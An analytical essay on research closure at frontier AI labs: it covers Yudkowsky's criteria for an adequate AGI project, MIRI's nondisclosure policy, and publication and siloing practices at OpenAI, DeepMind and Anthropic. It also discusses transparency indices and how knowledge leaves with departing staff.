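# Research closure at frontier AI labs: what they keep secret and how capability insights get out

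## What research closure demands and why

Research closure is an AI developer's ability to keep its capability insights within a trusted group rather than release them by default. A capability insight is any knowledge that helps someone build a more capable AI system, such as a network architecture, a training method, a recipe for preparing data, or a record of failed approaches. Machine learning researchers customarily publish much of what they find, and their standing depends on it, so an organisation that wants closure has to work against customs its own staff bring with them.

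The standard comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). By its own account, MIRI began in 2000 to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, then turned around 2003 to alignment, the problem of getting such a system to reliably do what its makers intend. In *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, Yudkowsky (2022) listed what a good project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) would need. He wrote the text in November 2017 for an AI researcher who had asked for such a list, and MIRI kept it private for four and a half years. Rob Bensinger of MIRI wrote in the *July 2022 Newsletter* (2022) that a project must satisfy all six criteria to have a realistic chance of preventing catastrophe when AGI arrives.

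Research closure is one of the six. The other five are trustworthy command (the people with legal and practical control understand the danger), operational security strong enough to stop spies from stealing the code, a credible commitment to the common good, an "alignment mindset" (someone with real technical authority can foresee how alignment might fail and devise deep fixes), and enough resources to stay at least a year ahead of less cautious competitors.

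The researcher had also asked what minimal, adequate and good performance would look like on each dimension. For closure Yudkowsky described three levels.

| Level | What it looks like inside the project |
|---|---|
| Token | The organisation accepts that some people want to keep code, architecture and some ideas secret. A researcher can decline to publish an obviously capability-relevant discovery, at moderate personal cost. |
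| Improving | Some of the staff understand why the secrets must stay in, and they form a closed silo with the leadership's sanction. Colleagues accept caution about what might count as a capability insight and do not take it for boasting, or for a trick to avoid writing papers. |
| Adequate | Everyone on the project understands and agrees with closure. The project silos any piece of information that some of its members do not need. |

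A silo here is a group inside an organisation that withholds its information from colleagues who do not need it. The levels of closure differ mostly in what people believe and in the social penalty a researcher faces for keeping quiet. They have little to do with rules; Yudkowsky lists nondisclosure agreements, for instance, under operational security. He also wrote that he tends to sort projects sharply into adequate and not adequate, so a project rated "improving" still fails.

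Two further remarks by Yudkowsky make the standard stricter than the table suggests. First, if a project with adequate closure merges with one that has only a silo, the combined project drops to the lower level, because the closed part is now a silo inside an open organisation. Second, closure depends on who is in command. Yudkowsky complained that Elon Musk, as of December 2015, apparently wanted to open-source superhumanly capable AI. Researchers cannot keep a system closed through their own discipline if the board can order its release. Yudkowsky therefore thinks adequate command includes a board that would not object if the technical leaders kept the means to erase the disks in case the board suddenly tried to give the system away.

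### The argument from the dangerous year

Yudkowsky's case for such strictness rests on a particular forecast of how AGI will arrive. It runs roughly as follows.

1. The first team to build AGI will not at first be able to direct it safely. The team wants it for one limited purpose, some act that prevents anyone else from destroying the world soon afterwards. In the scenario Yudkowsky thinks most likely, the team must work for at least a year before the system is safe enough even for that.
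2. Throughout that year the unfinished system is deadly in careless hands. Someone with a copy could remove safeguards, give up transparency in exchange for capability, and run it at full power.
3. If the code reaches the wider world during the year, catastrophe follows automatically. If it reaches several governments or commercial spies, catastrophe is still very likely, because at least one of them will misjudge the alignment problem and each will fear the others.
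4. A leak of ideas does the same damage more slowly. With the key ideas and architectural lessons in hand, a rival could build an unsafe version with about 10% of the labour, and sooner.
5. The careful team must therefore stay ahead for the whole year, which it can do only if neither its code nor its ideas get out.

The careful team succeeds only if its lead over its nearest rival is longer than the time its safety work takes, which Yudkowsky puts at twelve months or more. Stolen code cuts that lead to almost nothing. Leaked ideas could also cut a rival's development time to less than the safety work takes. A hypothetical rival with 50 researchers might need four years on its own, or 200 person-years. If leaked ideas reduced the labour to a tenth, the same staff would need 20 person-years and, if the work divides cleanly, would finish in under five months. Yudkowsky introduces the 10% figure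 as something he "would also expect" and does not derive or measure it.

The careful team would be slower than its rivals partly because it accepts restrictions that they ignore. MIRI's 2017 strategy, which Bensinger quoted at length under Yudkowsky's post, starts from a good long-run future and works back to a period of stability, then to a technology that ends the immediate danger, and then to an AGI with the bare minimum of capabilities for producing that technology. A follow-up note, *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"*, explains that every additional capability developers have to align adds difficulty and points of failure. The careful team also wants to understand how its system solves each part of a problem, and to reject changes that would spoil this understanding. A competitor that doesn't care about limiting capabilities or understanding its system can move faster,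 which is why MIRI asked for a technological edge as well as good intentions, and why it wrote in 2017 that no existing project met all its conditions. Bensinger repeated the judgement in 2022, writing that no AGI project was "anywhere near adequacy" on all six dimensions.

The argument depends partly on there being a single leading project. If several labs are within a few months of one another, none can stop for a year even if each withholds everything it knows, because closure can preserve a lead but cannot create one. Yudkowsky recognized this and set the adequate level of resources at a two-year lead over everyone else. In 2017 he named DeepMind, the London lab run by Demis Hassabis, as the obvious candidate, provided that it closed more of its research. Whether any lab has held a lead that large since then is an empirical question.

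The case for closure also assumes that alignment is hard, but not too hard. If alignment took a few weeks, a leak would do little harm and the argument would not depend on a year's lead. If it took a few decades, no realistic lead would be long enough, however tight the closure. Closure matters most between these extremes. MIRI's leaders have since become more pessimistic. They now think technical work is very unlikely to succeed in time, and put their main effort into seeking an international agreement to halt progress.

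The case for closure also assumes that insights matter more than hardware. The 10% figure is about labour, and saving labour saves a rival time only if a lack of labour is holding it back. A rival that has the ideas but lacks the chips and electricity gains much less from a leak, and one with vast computing power may hardly need the ideas. In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018), then MIRI's executive director, conceded a version of this point, that if deep learning was already on the brink of AGI, MIRI's own insights were less likely to have any influence on capabilities. Five years later, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 led some of MIRI's staff to think it more plausible that someone could build a world-destroying AGI with few or no further algorithmic advances. If they are right, fewer insights remain for closure to protect. Losing the trained system would be as dangerous as ever, but preventing its theft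 is mainly a job for security.

### Closure, security and commercial secrecy

Operational security protects against theft and espionage, while closure concerns what an organisation and its members choose to tell. Yudkowsky graded them separately. At his lowest level of security, strangers may not wander through the office. At the adequate level, major governments cannot steal the code unnoticed without an unusual effort, all staff pass the kind of screening used for government clearances, and the AGI runs in a guarded server room with no outside network connection instead of on Amazon's cloud.

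A lab can have either research closure or security without the other. Armed guards and encrypted disks don't keep a training method secret if the lab's researchers present it at a conference, and a competent intelligence service can still steal research from a lab that publishes nothing.

Some cases fall between closure and security. Ofer, a commenter on Yudkowsky's post, pointed out that even with adequate closure and excellent security, researchers can quit and use what they have learned at a competitor or their own company, without having stolen or published anything. Another commenter, Raemon, noted that neither the closure section nor the security section explains how to teach or test the skill of keeping a confidence. A third replied that clearances don't solve this, since their main use is to filter out likely spies, and that a better test is to offer a member of one team a bonus for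 extracting siloed information from another and see whether anyone reports the suspicious questions. This experiment would be cheap, and the post itself contains nothing as practical on this point.

Commercial secrecy also differs from closure. A company may hide launch dates, prices, customer lists or half-finished features, none of which helps anyone build a more capable system. It may also hide a training method purely because competitors would copy it. This has the same effect as closure, but only until the company would gain more from publicity, because it wants to recruit, impress investors or set a standard that others follow. Yudkowsky's higher levels address motive by requiring staff who understand why the information must stay in, which should make the secrecy hold when the incentives change.

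Closure also doesn't require a project to hide its existence or its conduct. Bensinger thought that an adequate project would probably want to advertise its adequacy loudly to attract talent and money. The publication of *Six Dimensions* is consistent with this, since the text disclosed strategy but no capability insights. Bensinger explained that MIRI released it because staff had wanted it out for years but hadn't managed a rewrite they liked, and because MIRI had come to expect more good from candid discussion.

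### What can leak

A lab's secrets differ in how they spread and in how much a recipient can do with them. *We summarized the top info hazard articles*, a forum post about dangerous information in biology, distinguishes between ideas that an actor did not already have, details of how to carry out a known idea, and mere attention drawn to a subject. It also lists information that is harmless today but becomes dangerous with later advances. The same distinctions apply to AI.

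Ideas leak most easily. A new architecture or training objective may fit into a few sentences, which one engineer can tell another over dinner, and after that no one can take it back. The recipient still has to make the idea work, but having the code removes much of that labour. Yudkowsky's standard for security covers code and any information that would let someone recreate it within about a year.

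Weights are the numerical parameters that a model acquires in training. Anyone who has them can run and modify the model without repeating the training or understanding the research behind it. Because they fill large files, they are easier to guard and encrypt than an idea. A data recipe describes how a developer collected, filtered, mixed and ordered its training material. Unlike the weights, it is short and easy to carry off, but outsiders can't simply work it out from the finished model.

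Know-how is the hardest to define. It includes knowing which experiments deserve computing power, how to tell a promising run from a broken one, and which attractive approaches have already failed. Much of it exists only in people's heads, so they take it with them when they leave. Yudkowsky meant this kind of knowledge when he listed "lessons learned" beside code and architecture among the things to keep from the wider field.

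The last thing a lab would have to keep secret is the fact that a method works. If a lab shows, without giving any details, that a certain kind of training produces a large jump in mathematical ability, rivals learn that the problem has a solution and that money spent looking for it is not wasted. A lab that sells access to its models can hardly avoid revealing this, even if it keeps everything else secret, because its customers see the result.

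### A small trial of closure at MIRI

MIRI adopted a policy close to research closure in 2018. On 22 November, Soares announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would stay internal unless MIRI explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit. Axios covered the decision in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) and quoted Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, who thought it useful if only because it would generate data on what happens when a research organisation does this. OpenAI had already written in its charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing in future.

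MIRI kept its research programme secret only partly because of danger. The programme sought new foundations for optimisation, the process by which a learning system improves, that would be easier to understand and align than the usual methods. Soares could not tell in advance whether success would help capabilities. The results might be like interval arithmetic, a way of calculating with guaranteed error bounds, which makes computations more trustworthy but not faster. They might instead be like probability theory, which doesn't classify photographs by itself but underlies the methods that do. In that case, wide release could do harm that might take five or ten years to show.

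He also gave a psychological reason, which was that researchers who expected to publish shied away from ideas they had not yet checked for danger. At MIRI retreats where everyone understood that nothing would be shared outside, they reported thinking more freely. The policy was meant to help researchers talk openly with each other by letting them check an idea for danger before sharing it with the world, rather than before telling a colleague.

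Soares expected closure to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit and assess new researchers, get outside criticism, and show donors what their money had funded. He also admitted that the longer MIRI waited to release a result, the more likely someone else would find it independently, duplicating the work.

In its 2019 fundraising post, MIRI still referred readers to its 2018 reasons for keeping most of its work private. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares reported that the secret programme had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He was unsure whether to blame the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. He did not mention secrecy as a cause, but it is hard to rule out because the programme got so little outside feedback. Most of MIRI's other research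 was still nondisclosed by default then, with exceptions such as Scott Garrabrant's work on Cartesian frames, a mathematical model of agency. MIRI does not seem to have ever announced an end to the policy.

Confidentiality outlasted the programme. Thomas Kwa worked at MIRI from September 2022 to September 2023, and in the dialogue *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* he and others discussed the habits of his small team. The worry was that Soares and Yudkowsky might have a way of thinking, something even vaguer than know-how, that was good for both alignment and capabilities. If the team talked freely, it could spread through the alignment community and reach OpenAI. In the comments, one member roughly estimated a 15% chance that the mindset was useful and, if so, a 15% to 50% chance that it would spread, depending on how much the team talked, for a combined chance of about 2% to 7.5%.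 Earlier, with more faith in the methods, the same person would have started from 45%, for a combined chance of about 7% to 22%.

Kwa concluded that the team had lacked the evidence for this belief and "should have shared more". Soares replied that he gave only some probability to having ideas that could speed up capabilities, and was far from confident that any of them worked. He said he had let the team's leader, Vivek Hebbar, judge what its obligations were. Another participant had heard that some people found MIRI's norms fairly paralysing. So not everyone who worked under the rules had the freedom of thought that Soares reported from closed retreats.

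This is a weak test of closure. Soares himself guessed in 2018 that most outsiders would see no practical interest in the research, so the policy never had to keep it from rivals who badly wanted it. There is better evidence for the costs he predicted than for the benefits. Conjecture, an AI safety company that published its own internal policy on hazardous information, also acknowledged that secrecy can hurt productivity, but still thought such policies essential for anyone training and experimenting on large models.

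### The six-month objection

The most direct challenge to closure appears in Yudkowsky's own description of its token level. He wrote that whenever a researcher at that level proposes to hold something back, somebody answers that another group will probably publish a similar idea six months later, and suspects the researcher of hubris for thinking otherwise. Yudkowsky treats this reply as a symptom of a weak culture but does not show that it is false.

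Closure can be useful even if rivals eventually rediscover what a lab withholds. Suppose they rediscover every insight exactly six months after a closed lab finds it. The lab then keeps a six-month lead, where full publication would leave it with almost none. Yudkowsky's argument requires a lead of at least twelve months, so six falls well short, though eighteen might be enough. If insights escape within weeks, through papers, departing staff or imitation, closure brings very little benefit in return for the drawbacks that Soares listed. How long a withheld insight stays exclusive and how it gets out are factual questions about particular labs.

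## What the labs publish and what they withhold

Labs control publication more fully than any other way their findings get out. A lab can publish a finding in a research paper, which describes a method in enough detail for others to repeat it and usually goes to a conference or journal whose reviewers can ask for missing details. It can also use a technical report, its own document about a model. No outside reviewer vets these reports, so their detail ranges from a full recipe to almost nothing. A model card or system card is narrower and covers how the developer tested a model and which risks it found. A blog post can contain anything. The lab can also keep a finding in its internal files, where most failed experiments presumably end up.

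These documents can contain results, methods or both. A result is something a system can do, such as pass an exam or prove a theorem. A method is how the developer built the system. Labs mostly withhold methods, although rivals can still learn from a result that a problem has a solution.

For about a decade, the large technology companies published their research. They drew academics into industry with higher pay and a promise that they could keep publishing, according to Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances*. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, the race to sell AI products sped up, and the top AI firms began asking employees to keep their accomplishments secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing papers. Google changed its practice in early 2023.

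### The GPT-4 report

The clearest break came in March 2023 with OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report*. Only a few sentences cover how OpenAI built the model, and everything they describe was already common practice. GPT-4 is a transformer, the standard architecture for language models. OpenAI trained it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in documents from the internet and from licensed sources, then adjusted it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's ratings of a model's answers steer further training.

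The "GPT-4 Technical Report" calls the model "Transformer-style" but gives no further details of its architecture, and it omits the model's size, the hardware, the amount of training computation, the construction of the dataset and the training method. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, three years earlier, had included the model's size and the proportions of its training data. OpenAI explained the change by "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models like GPT-4". It did not say which reason applied to which omission, and since both favoured withholding details, the omissions cannot show which mattered more. OpenAI kept control of the decision, but wrote that it planned to show further details to third parties who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

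In one part of the report the two reasons pulled in different directions. OpenAI described how it had forecast GPT-4's performance before the training run finished. It trained much smaller models with the same methods and measured each one's loss, a number that is higher the worse a model predicts text. It then fitted the curve

L(C) = aC^b + c

where C is training computation, a and b set how quickly the loss falls, and c is the part that no amount of computation removes. The small models had used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. Shortly after the big run began, OpenAI extended the curve and predicted the final loss on a body of its own code that it had kept out of the training data. The prediction was accurate.

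OpenAI did something similar for a practical skill, writing short Python programs from the HumanEval test. For a subset of the problems it found the approximate relationship

−E[log(pass rate)] = αC^(−k)

with positive constants α and k, so that the left side shrinks towards zero, and the pass rate climbs towards 100%, as computation grows. This time the small models had used up to a thousandth of GPT-4's computation. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and registered its predictions in advance. They held up well, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

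OpenAI's published forecasts of GPT-4's performance are partly a capability insight. They showed rivals that small experiments can predict the results of a large training run, which a company wants to know before paying for one. OpenAI said it published them for safety reasons. It thought developers should be able to foresee what a model will be capable of, and it hoped that registering predictions would become normal. But its graphs gave computation only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers cannot recover the actual amount, and it did not explain how it built training software that scaled so predictably. Rivals therefore learned very little about how to make such forecasts themselves.

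The GPT-4 Technical Report consists mostly of results. GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored around the bottom 10%. OpenAI listed dozens of exam scores, including poor ones in competitive programming. It also disclosed a few facts about training because they affected how to read the results. The base model did as well as the RLHF version on multiple-choice exams, which suggests that the exam skills came mostly from the first stage of training. OpenAI had also deliberately trained GPT-4 on part of the training set of a grade-school mathematics benchmark.

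Outsiders soon tried to work out what the GPT-4 report had omitted. *GPT-4 Architecture Infrastructure*, from SemiAnalysis, a newsletter on chips and AI infrastructure, is an unconfirmed account that describes GPT-4 as a sparse model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. It attributes the design to the cost of serving the model to users, which it estimates at several times the cost of training. If the account is right, the architecture did not stay secret for long.

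### DeepMind's embargo

Google DeepMind moved from publishing openly to formally delaying some papers. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, reported stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to a summary in The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Under the new rules, DeepMind held "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months before release. Two people with knowledge of the matter said researchers often had to convince several staff members that a paper deserved publication, according to an extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). One current researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." The remark refers to the 2017 work in which Google researchers introduced the transformer,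 the architecture OpenAI later used for GPT-4.

Some of the withheld work had little to do with methods. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that researchers said DeepMind had held back papers showing weaker performance by Google's own models, as well as research highlighting weaknesses in OpenAI's. Embarrassment would explain withholding the first kind. The second is harder to explain, since DeepMind would seem to gain from publishing a competitor's weaknesses. Neither kind would ordinarily help anyone build a more capable system, though a detailed account of a model's weakness might help its developer fix it.

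DeepMind's procedure goes well beyond the token level of Yudkowsky's scale, where a researcher who wants to keep a discovery quiet has to make a personal sacrifice to do so. At DeepMind, researchers now have to persuade others to let them publish. But Yudkowsky's higher levels also require staff to understand why the secrets must be kept, and the people who spoke to the Financial Times sounded more as if they resented the secrecy. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* reproduces a passage in which a former researcher complains that products now come before sharing findings with the public. The newspaper's seven sources chose to talk, so they may not be representative of a large laboratory.

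The embargo also guarantees only half of the twelve-month lead that Yudkowsky's argument requires. The real delay is longer because researchers must write up a finding before the embargo can start, and DeepMind may use the method internally in the meantime. Even so, papers under the embargo are still expected to come out, whereas Yudkowsky means closure with no end date.

DeepMind also still publishes research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), which compared the output of AI companies and universities, found that DeepMind's papers on generative AI had more citations than those of the top four academic institutions combined. Citations take years to build up, so this mostly reflects what DeepMind published before the rules tightened.

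Google was also slow to publish documents that it could have released while keeping its research secret. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, while advertising that the model beat competitors on benchmarks by "meaningful margins". On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that the model had been tested before release and that documentation was "forthcoming". Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reported that the card was still missing a week later. Google published a simplified six-page card three weeks after the model first became public. According to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025), British lawmakers later accused the company of a breach of trust because it had promised at an international summit to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks. OpenAI had also published the system card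 for its Deep Research product weeks late.

### Anthropic's policy

Anthropic has the most explicit rule, and the only one of these that rests on safety alone. In Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), which appeared a few days before the GPT-4 report, the company sorted its research into three areas:

1. Capabilities research makes AI systems better at tasks in general. Anthropic's examples include making language models more efficient and improving the algorithms for reinforcement learning.
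2. Alignment capabilities research develops ways to train systems to be more helpful, honest and harmless.
3. Alignment science studies whether systems really are aligned and how well the training methods work.

Anthropic wrote that it generally does not publish capabilities research, because it does not want to speed up progress in capabilities. What it publishes therefore depends largely on how it classifies each project. RLHF makes a model a better product as well as better behaved, and so does Constitutional AI, Anthropic's published method of training a model against a set of written principles. Anthropic acknowledged a debate over whether RLHF "really" was safety research, and said that it was. The company could follow its own rule and still publish safety research that speeds up capabilities.

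The policy also covered results. Anthropic said it tried to be thoughtful about demonstrating frontier capabilities, even without publishing anything about them. It trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of offering it to the public. By March 2023 it had begun to release Claude, saying that the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. This restraint must have been expensive, since Anthropic had a working model months before ChatGPT showed how large the market was.

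Anthropic has since stopped following the half of its policy about results. Beginning with Claude 3 Opus in 2024, it released models that it presented as advancing the frontier. The half about methods is harder to check from outside, because a company that follows such a rule leaves nothing to examine. The little evidence available is consistent with the policy, but also with ordinary commercial secrecy, since Anthropic's 2025 disclosures lacked detail on the same subjects as its competitors' did. Since 2023 Anthropic has kept the restriction that suits its business and relaxed the one that lost it customers. This doesn't prove that the safety reason was insincere, but it makes the surviving restriction weak evidence that the reason was sincere.

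### What the Transparency Index measures

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the fullest comparison across companies and the best guide to xAI and Meta. A team based mainly at Stanford scores each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what it discloses about its flagship model. When the first edition came out in October 2023, Rishi Bommasani, one of the team's leaders, said that companies in the field were becoming less transparent (Stanford HAI, *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2023). The average score that year was 37. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average rose to 58 in 2024 and then fell to about 40 in 2025.

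Both the rise and the fall partly reflect changes in how the team gathered information and which companies it scored. In 2023 the team relied on information that was already public. In 2024 it asked companies to submit reports, and they disclosed new information on an average of about 17 indicators each, which accounts for much of the improvement. For 2025 the team rewrote the indicators. It also set stricter standards for several of them, according to the project's own page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The team scored four companies for the first time that year, and two of them, xAI and Midjourney, came last with 14 points each, which pulled the average down.

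The changes for individual companies are more informative, because everyone faced the same new test.

| Company | Change in score, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | −2 |
| Anthropic | −5 |
| Google | −6 |
| OpenAI | −14 |
| Meta | −29 |
| Mistral | −37 |

The five American companies in the table lost about 11 points on average, or under 7 without Meta. Stricter marking could explain the small drops at Amazon, Anthropic and Google. It is a less convincing explanation for OpenAI, and it can hardly account for Meta, which lost half its score. Among the six companies scored in every edition, Meta and OpenAI fell from first and second in 2023 to last and second to last in 2025.

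Because the indicators were rewritten, it is also hard to list exactly which items fell. The reversal is clearest for computing power. In 2024 several companies revealed for the first time how much computation and what hardware they had used. In 2025 training computation was among the most opaque topics, along with training data, how people use the models and how the models affect the economy. Wan and colleagues give the example of AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer and one of the highest scorers. In 2024 it disclosed that it had used 6 × 10^23 operations to train its model, and it estimated the energy use and carbon emissions. A year later it disclosed none of these for its new flagship model.

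Many of the indicators have little to do with research closure, such as those on water consumption, the pay of data workers, whistleblower protection and terms of use. Perhaps 20, on a generous count, cover information that would help a competitor build a better model, for example a detailed description of the architecture, the techniques for processing data, the objective at each stage of training, or code that lets outsiders train the model. A project could withhold all of that and still score close to 80. The large developers score far lower. Wan and colleagues put Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba in a middle group with an average of 36.

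xAI's score of 14 means that it discloses very little of any kind, not that it guards its capability insights better than Anthropic does. The company did not submit a report, so the team had to collect the information itself. The team classed Meta as an open developer, one that releases the trained parameters of its flagship model for anyone to download. Meta still released them in 2025, but it told the public much less than before about how it had made the model. Its score therefore does not directly measure what it would disclose about a closed model, though the decline is discouraging for anyone who hopes for openness.

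The index shows that companies respond somewhat to pressure. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, ranked in the exact middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that such companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but have no reason to seek a high one. IBM, which sells mainly to other businesses, scored 95. It evidently decided that being open about its models helps sell them.

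### Counting papers

The other large measurement counts scientific papers. In July 2026 Quentin Loisel, Alejandro Sandoval-Lentisco and John Ioannidis, a Stanford professor known for challenging the reliability of medical research, posted a preprint called *Negligible participation in the scientific literature of AI unicorn startups*. They took 317 AI companies, each worth at least a billion dollars, and searched for papers from 1998 to 2025 in which the company had led the research, excluding those to which it had only contributed.

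More than half of AI unicorns, 166 companies, had published no research papers, according to Herald Business' *Over half of AI unicorns have published zero research papers*. Only 24 had a paper that other researchers had cited more than 200 times. In 2025 the unicorns led about 950 of the roughly 919,000 AI papers published worldwide, or 0.1%. Sixteen of the companies produced 60% of the group's papers and received 92% of its citations.

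OpenAI received 39.4% of the citations, ahead of the Chinese facial-recognition company Megvii with 26.6%. But only eight people at OpenAI, which now employs about 4,500, had written five or more papers. OpenAI's influence on the literature comes from a small number of famous papers. Because the study adds up citations over many years, a company that published highly cited papers in 2020 and then stopped would still look productive.

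The headline figure is a poor measure of closure. Many of the 166 companies probably build applications on other people's models and have few capability insights to hide. The count excludes blog posts and technical reports, where OpenAI and Anthropic now put much of what they disclose. It also excludes Google, which is not a startup. Ioannidis and his colleagues note that they could not capture work that companies circulated only internally or that researchers published without naming their employer.

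Their concern is verification. Ioannidis had earlier criticised Theranos, the blood-testing startup that raised money on claims no published research supported, and he coined the term "stealth research" for the practice. The preprint found no relationship between a company's valuation and its number of papers (a correlation of 0.017). Investors do not seem to reward publication, so a company that stops publishing would lose little investment as a result.

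### Results without methods

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model that it had not released. That is more documents than most research groups produce in decades, but a company can publish proofs without explaining how it trained the model that wrote them. Readers can check a proof line by line without knowing the model's size, its training data, or how many failed attempts came first.

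In most sciences a reader has to know the method to trust the result, which is why Ioannidis wants companies to publish. Mathematics is an exception, because a reader can check a proof without knowing how it was found. Even so, *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026), an article on the Greek news site Enikos, reports that later the same month leading mathematicians were in open dispute over OpenAI and the solution of a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. The article connects the dispute with wider fears about false references and fabricated data in AI-generated papers, and with the need for humans to keep checking them.

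The manuscripts are still useful to rivals. They show that some way of training a model produces original mathematics in quantity, and which areas the model handles well. A competitor would consider this when deciding how to use its computing power. The GPT-4 report gave similar evidence on a smaller scale in its table of exam results. A lab with a strict closure policy would have to be cautious about such demonstrations, as Anthropic was in 2022, but a company that wants customers, staff and investors will usually publicize its results as widely as it can.

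### Whether commercial secrecy counts

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all withhold much of what they know about building their strongest models. Companies keep these commercial secrets without anyone having to persuade them, and while the secrecy lasts, it keeps a training method from rivals as effectively as research closure would.

The two come apart when one looks at which information each motive would keep in.

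| Information | A project that wants closure | A company that wants profit |
|---|---|---|
| A new training method | Withholds it indefinitely | Withholds it while it gives an advantage |
| A striking new ability | Hesitates to show it | Advertises it |
| Evidence that its own model is worse than a rival's | Can release it | Prefers to withhold it |
| Results of safety tests | Releases them, unless they contain dangerous details | Releases them when customers or governments insist |

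DeepMind's reported conduct fits the right-hand column better on almost every row. It delayed publishing methods for six months, promoted Gemini 2.5 Pro's benchmark results immediately, held back unflattering comparisons and released the model card late. As a result, outsiders trying to judge how dangerous a system is get less information than closure would allow, while competitors get more.

The labs' history suggests that their secrecy would not last if publishing became profitable again. Through the 2010s the companies published because it attracted researchers, and they stopped when ChatGPT made the research itself more valuable than the goodwill. The insights were no more dangerous than they had been a few months earlier. A company that had fallen behind might even publish to make a leader's advantage worthless.

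A serious counterargument is that a secret becomes more valuable as the system it helps to build becomes more valuable. A company close to AGI, with a real lead, would have more commercial reason to keep its methods secret than any company has today, so the profit motive for secrecy might be strongest in the year that worries Yudkowsky. This seems right for the leader's methods, but it is less reassuring about other labs. A lab in third place loses less by publishing, and several labs in a close race may each hold some of the important ideas.

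Commercial secrecy also lets whoever runs the company decide what is strategic, and reverse that decision when their interests change. A researcher who keeps quiet only because a reviewer refused permission to publish may take the idea to an employer who pays more for it.

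## What employees know and what leaves with them

A researcher who changes employers takes everything they remember with them. How much of a lab's knowledge reaches a rival this way depends on how much each person knows and how many people join that rival. The lab can limit what each person knows with silos, and the number who join the rival depends on the job market and the law.

A rough calculation shows how silos and job moves interact. Suppose each employee knows a fraction s of the lab's capability insights, picked at random, and k employees join the same rival. The share of the insights that at least one of them knows is then

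1 − (1 − s)^k

| Share of insights each person knows | 1 leaver | 8 leavers | 20 leavers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 10% | 57% | 88% |
| 2% | 2% | 15% | 33% |

A lab could realistically lose eight people to a competitor in quick succession. According to Mondaq's *XAI V. OpenAI*, that many engineers and executives allegedly left xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, for OpenAI in the summer of 2025. If a lab has no silos, the first person to leave can take everything it knows. Strict silos help a good deal, but they too gradually fail if people keep leaving.

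The formula overstates the loss when colleagues leave together, because they often come from the same team and know the same things. It understates the loss when a research leader leaves. Leaders need to know much more than the average employee to decide how the parts of a model fit together, so silos protect a lab least when one leaves. Rivals also pay the most to hire them.

### Silos inside the labs

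Access to secrets at the leading labs used to be broad. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher OpenAI fired in April 2024, wrote two months later in his essay series *Situational Awareness* that thousands of people there could reach the most important secrets, with hardly any vetting or siloing. He had a grievance against OpenAI, but the company soon acted as if it saw a similar problem.

In July 2025 the Financial Times, citing unnamed people close to OpenAI, reported that the company had tightened its controls on sensitive information and its vetting of staff, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). Under a system called "information tenting", employees must be formally "read in" to a project before they can see or discuss it, and the rule separates even senior staff from one another, City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new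 AI battle* reports. One such project was o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, which OpenAI developed under the codename Strawberry. Only staff cleared for Strawberry could discuss it in shared office space, according to Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*. OpenAI also moved sensitive projects onto offline computers.

On paper this goes beyond Yudkowsky's "improving" level, a single closed silo, and approaches his "adequate" level, where a project keeps information from any member who does not need it. But the tents were large, and one person familiar with the policy told the Financial Times, "You either had everything or nothing." Someone who has everything about a project can take all of it to a competitor, whereas finer divisions would have limited each person to a part. OpenAI has since refined the system, according to Maginative.

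OpenAI reportedly also had a commercial motive, which was to protect its intellectual property from corporate espionage. It sped up the changes after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025 that was allegedly trained on data from ChatGPT. Silos can't prevent that kind of copying, because a rival can collect a model's answers without knowing anyone at the lab. But they do limit what a departing employee can pass on, which may prove more useful. The changes also slowed collaboration and frustrated some teams, according to City AM. OpenAI's rules therefore look adequate, but its culture seems to be at the improving level at best.

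Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described something closer to Yudkowsky's idea in an August 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Anthropic had found what he called compute multipliers, methods that make training more efficient and so have the same effect as extra computing power. It told people about each multiplier only if they needed to know, so many employees could leak one of these secrets but very few could leak them all. Amodei compared this to how intelligence agencies divide information.

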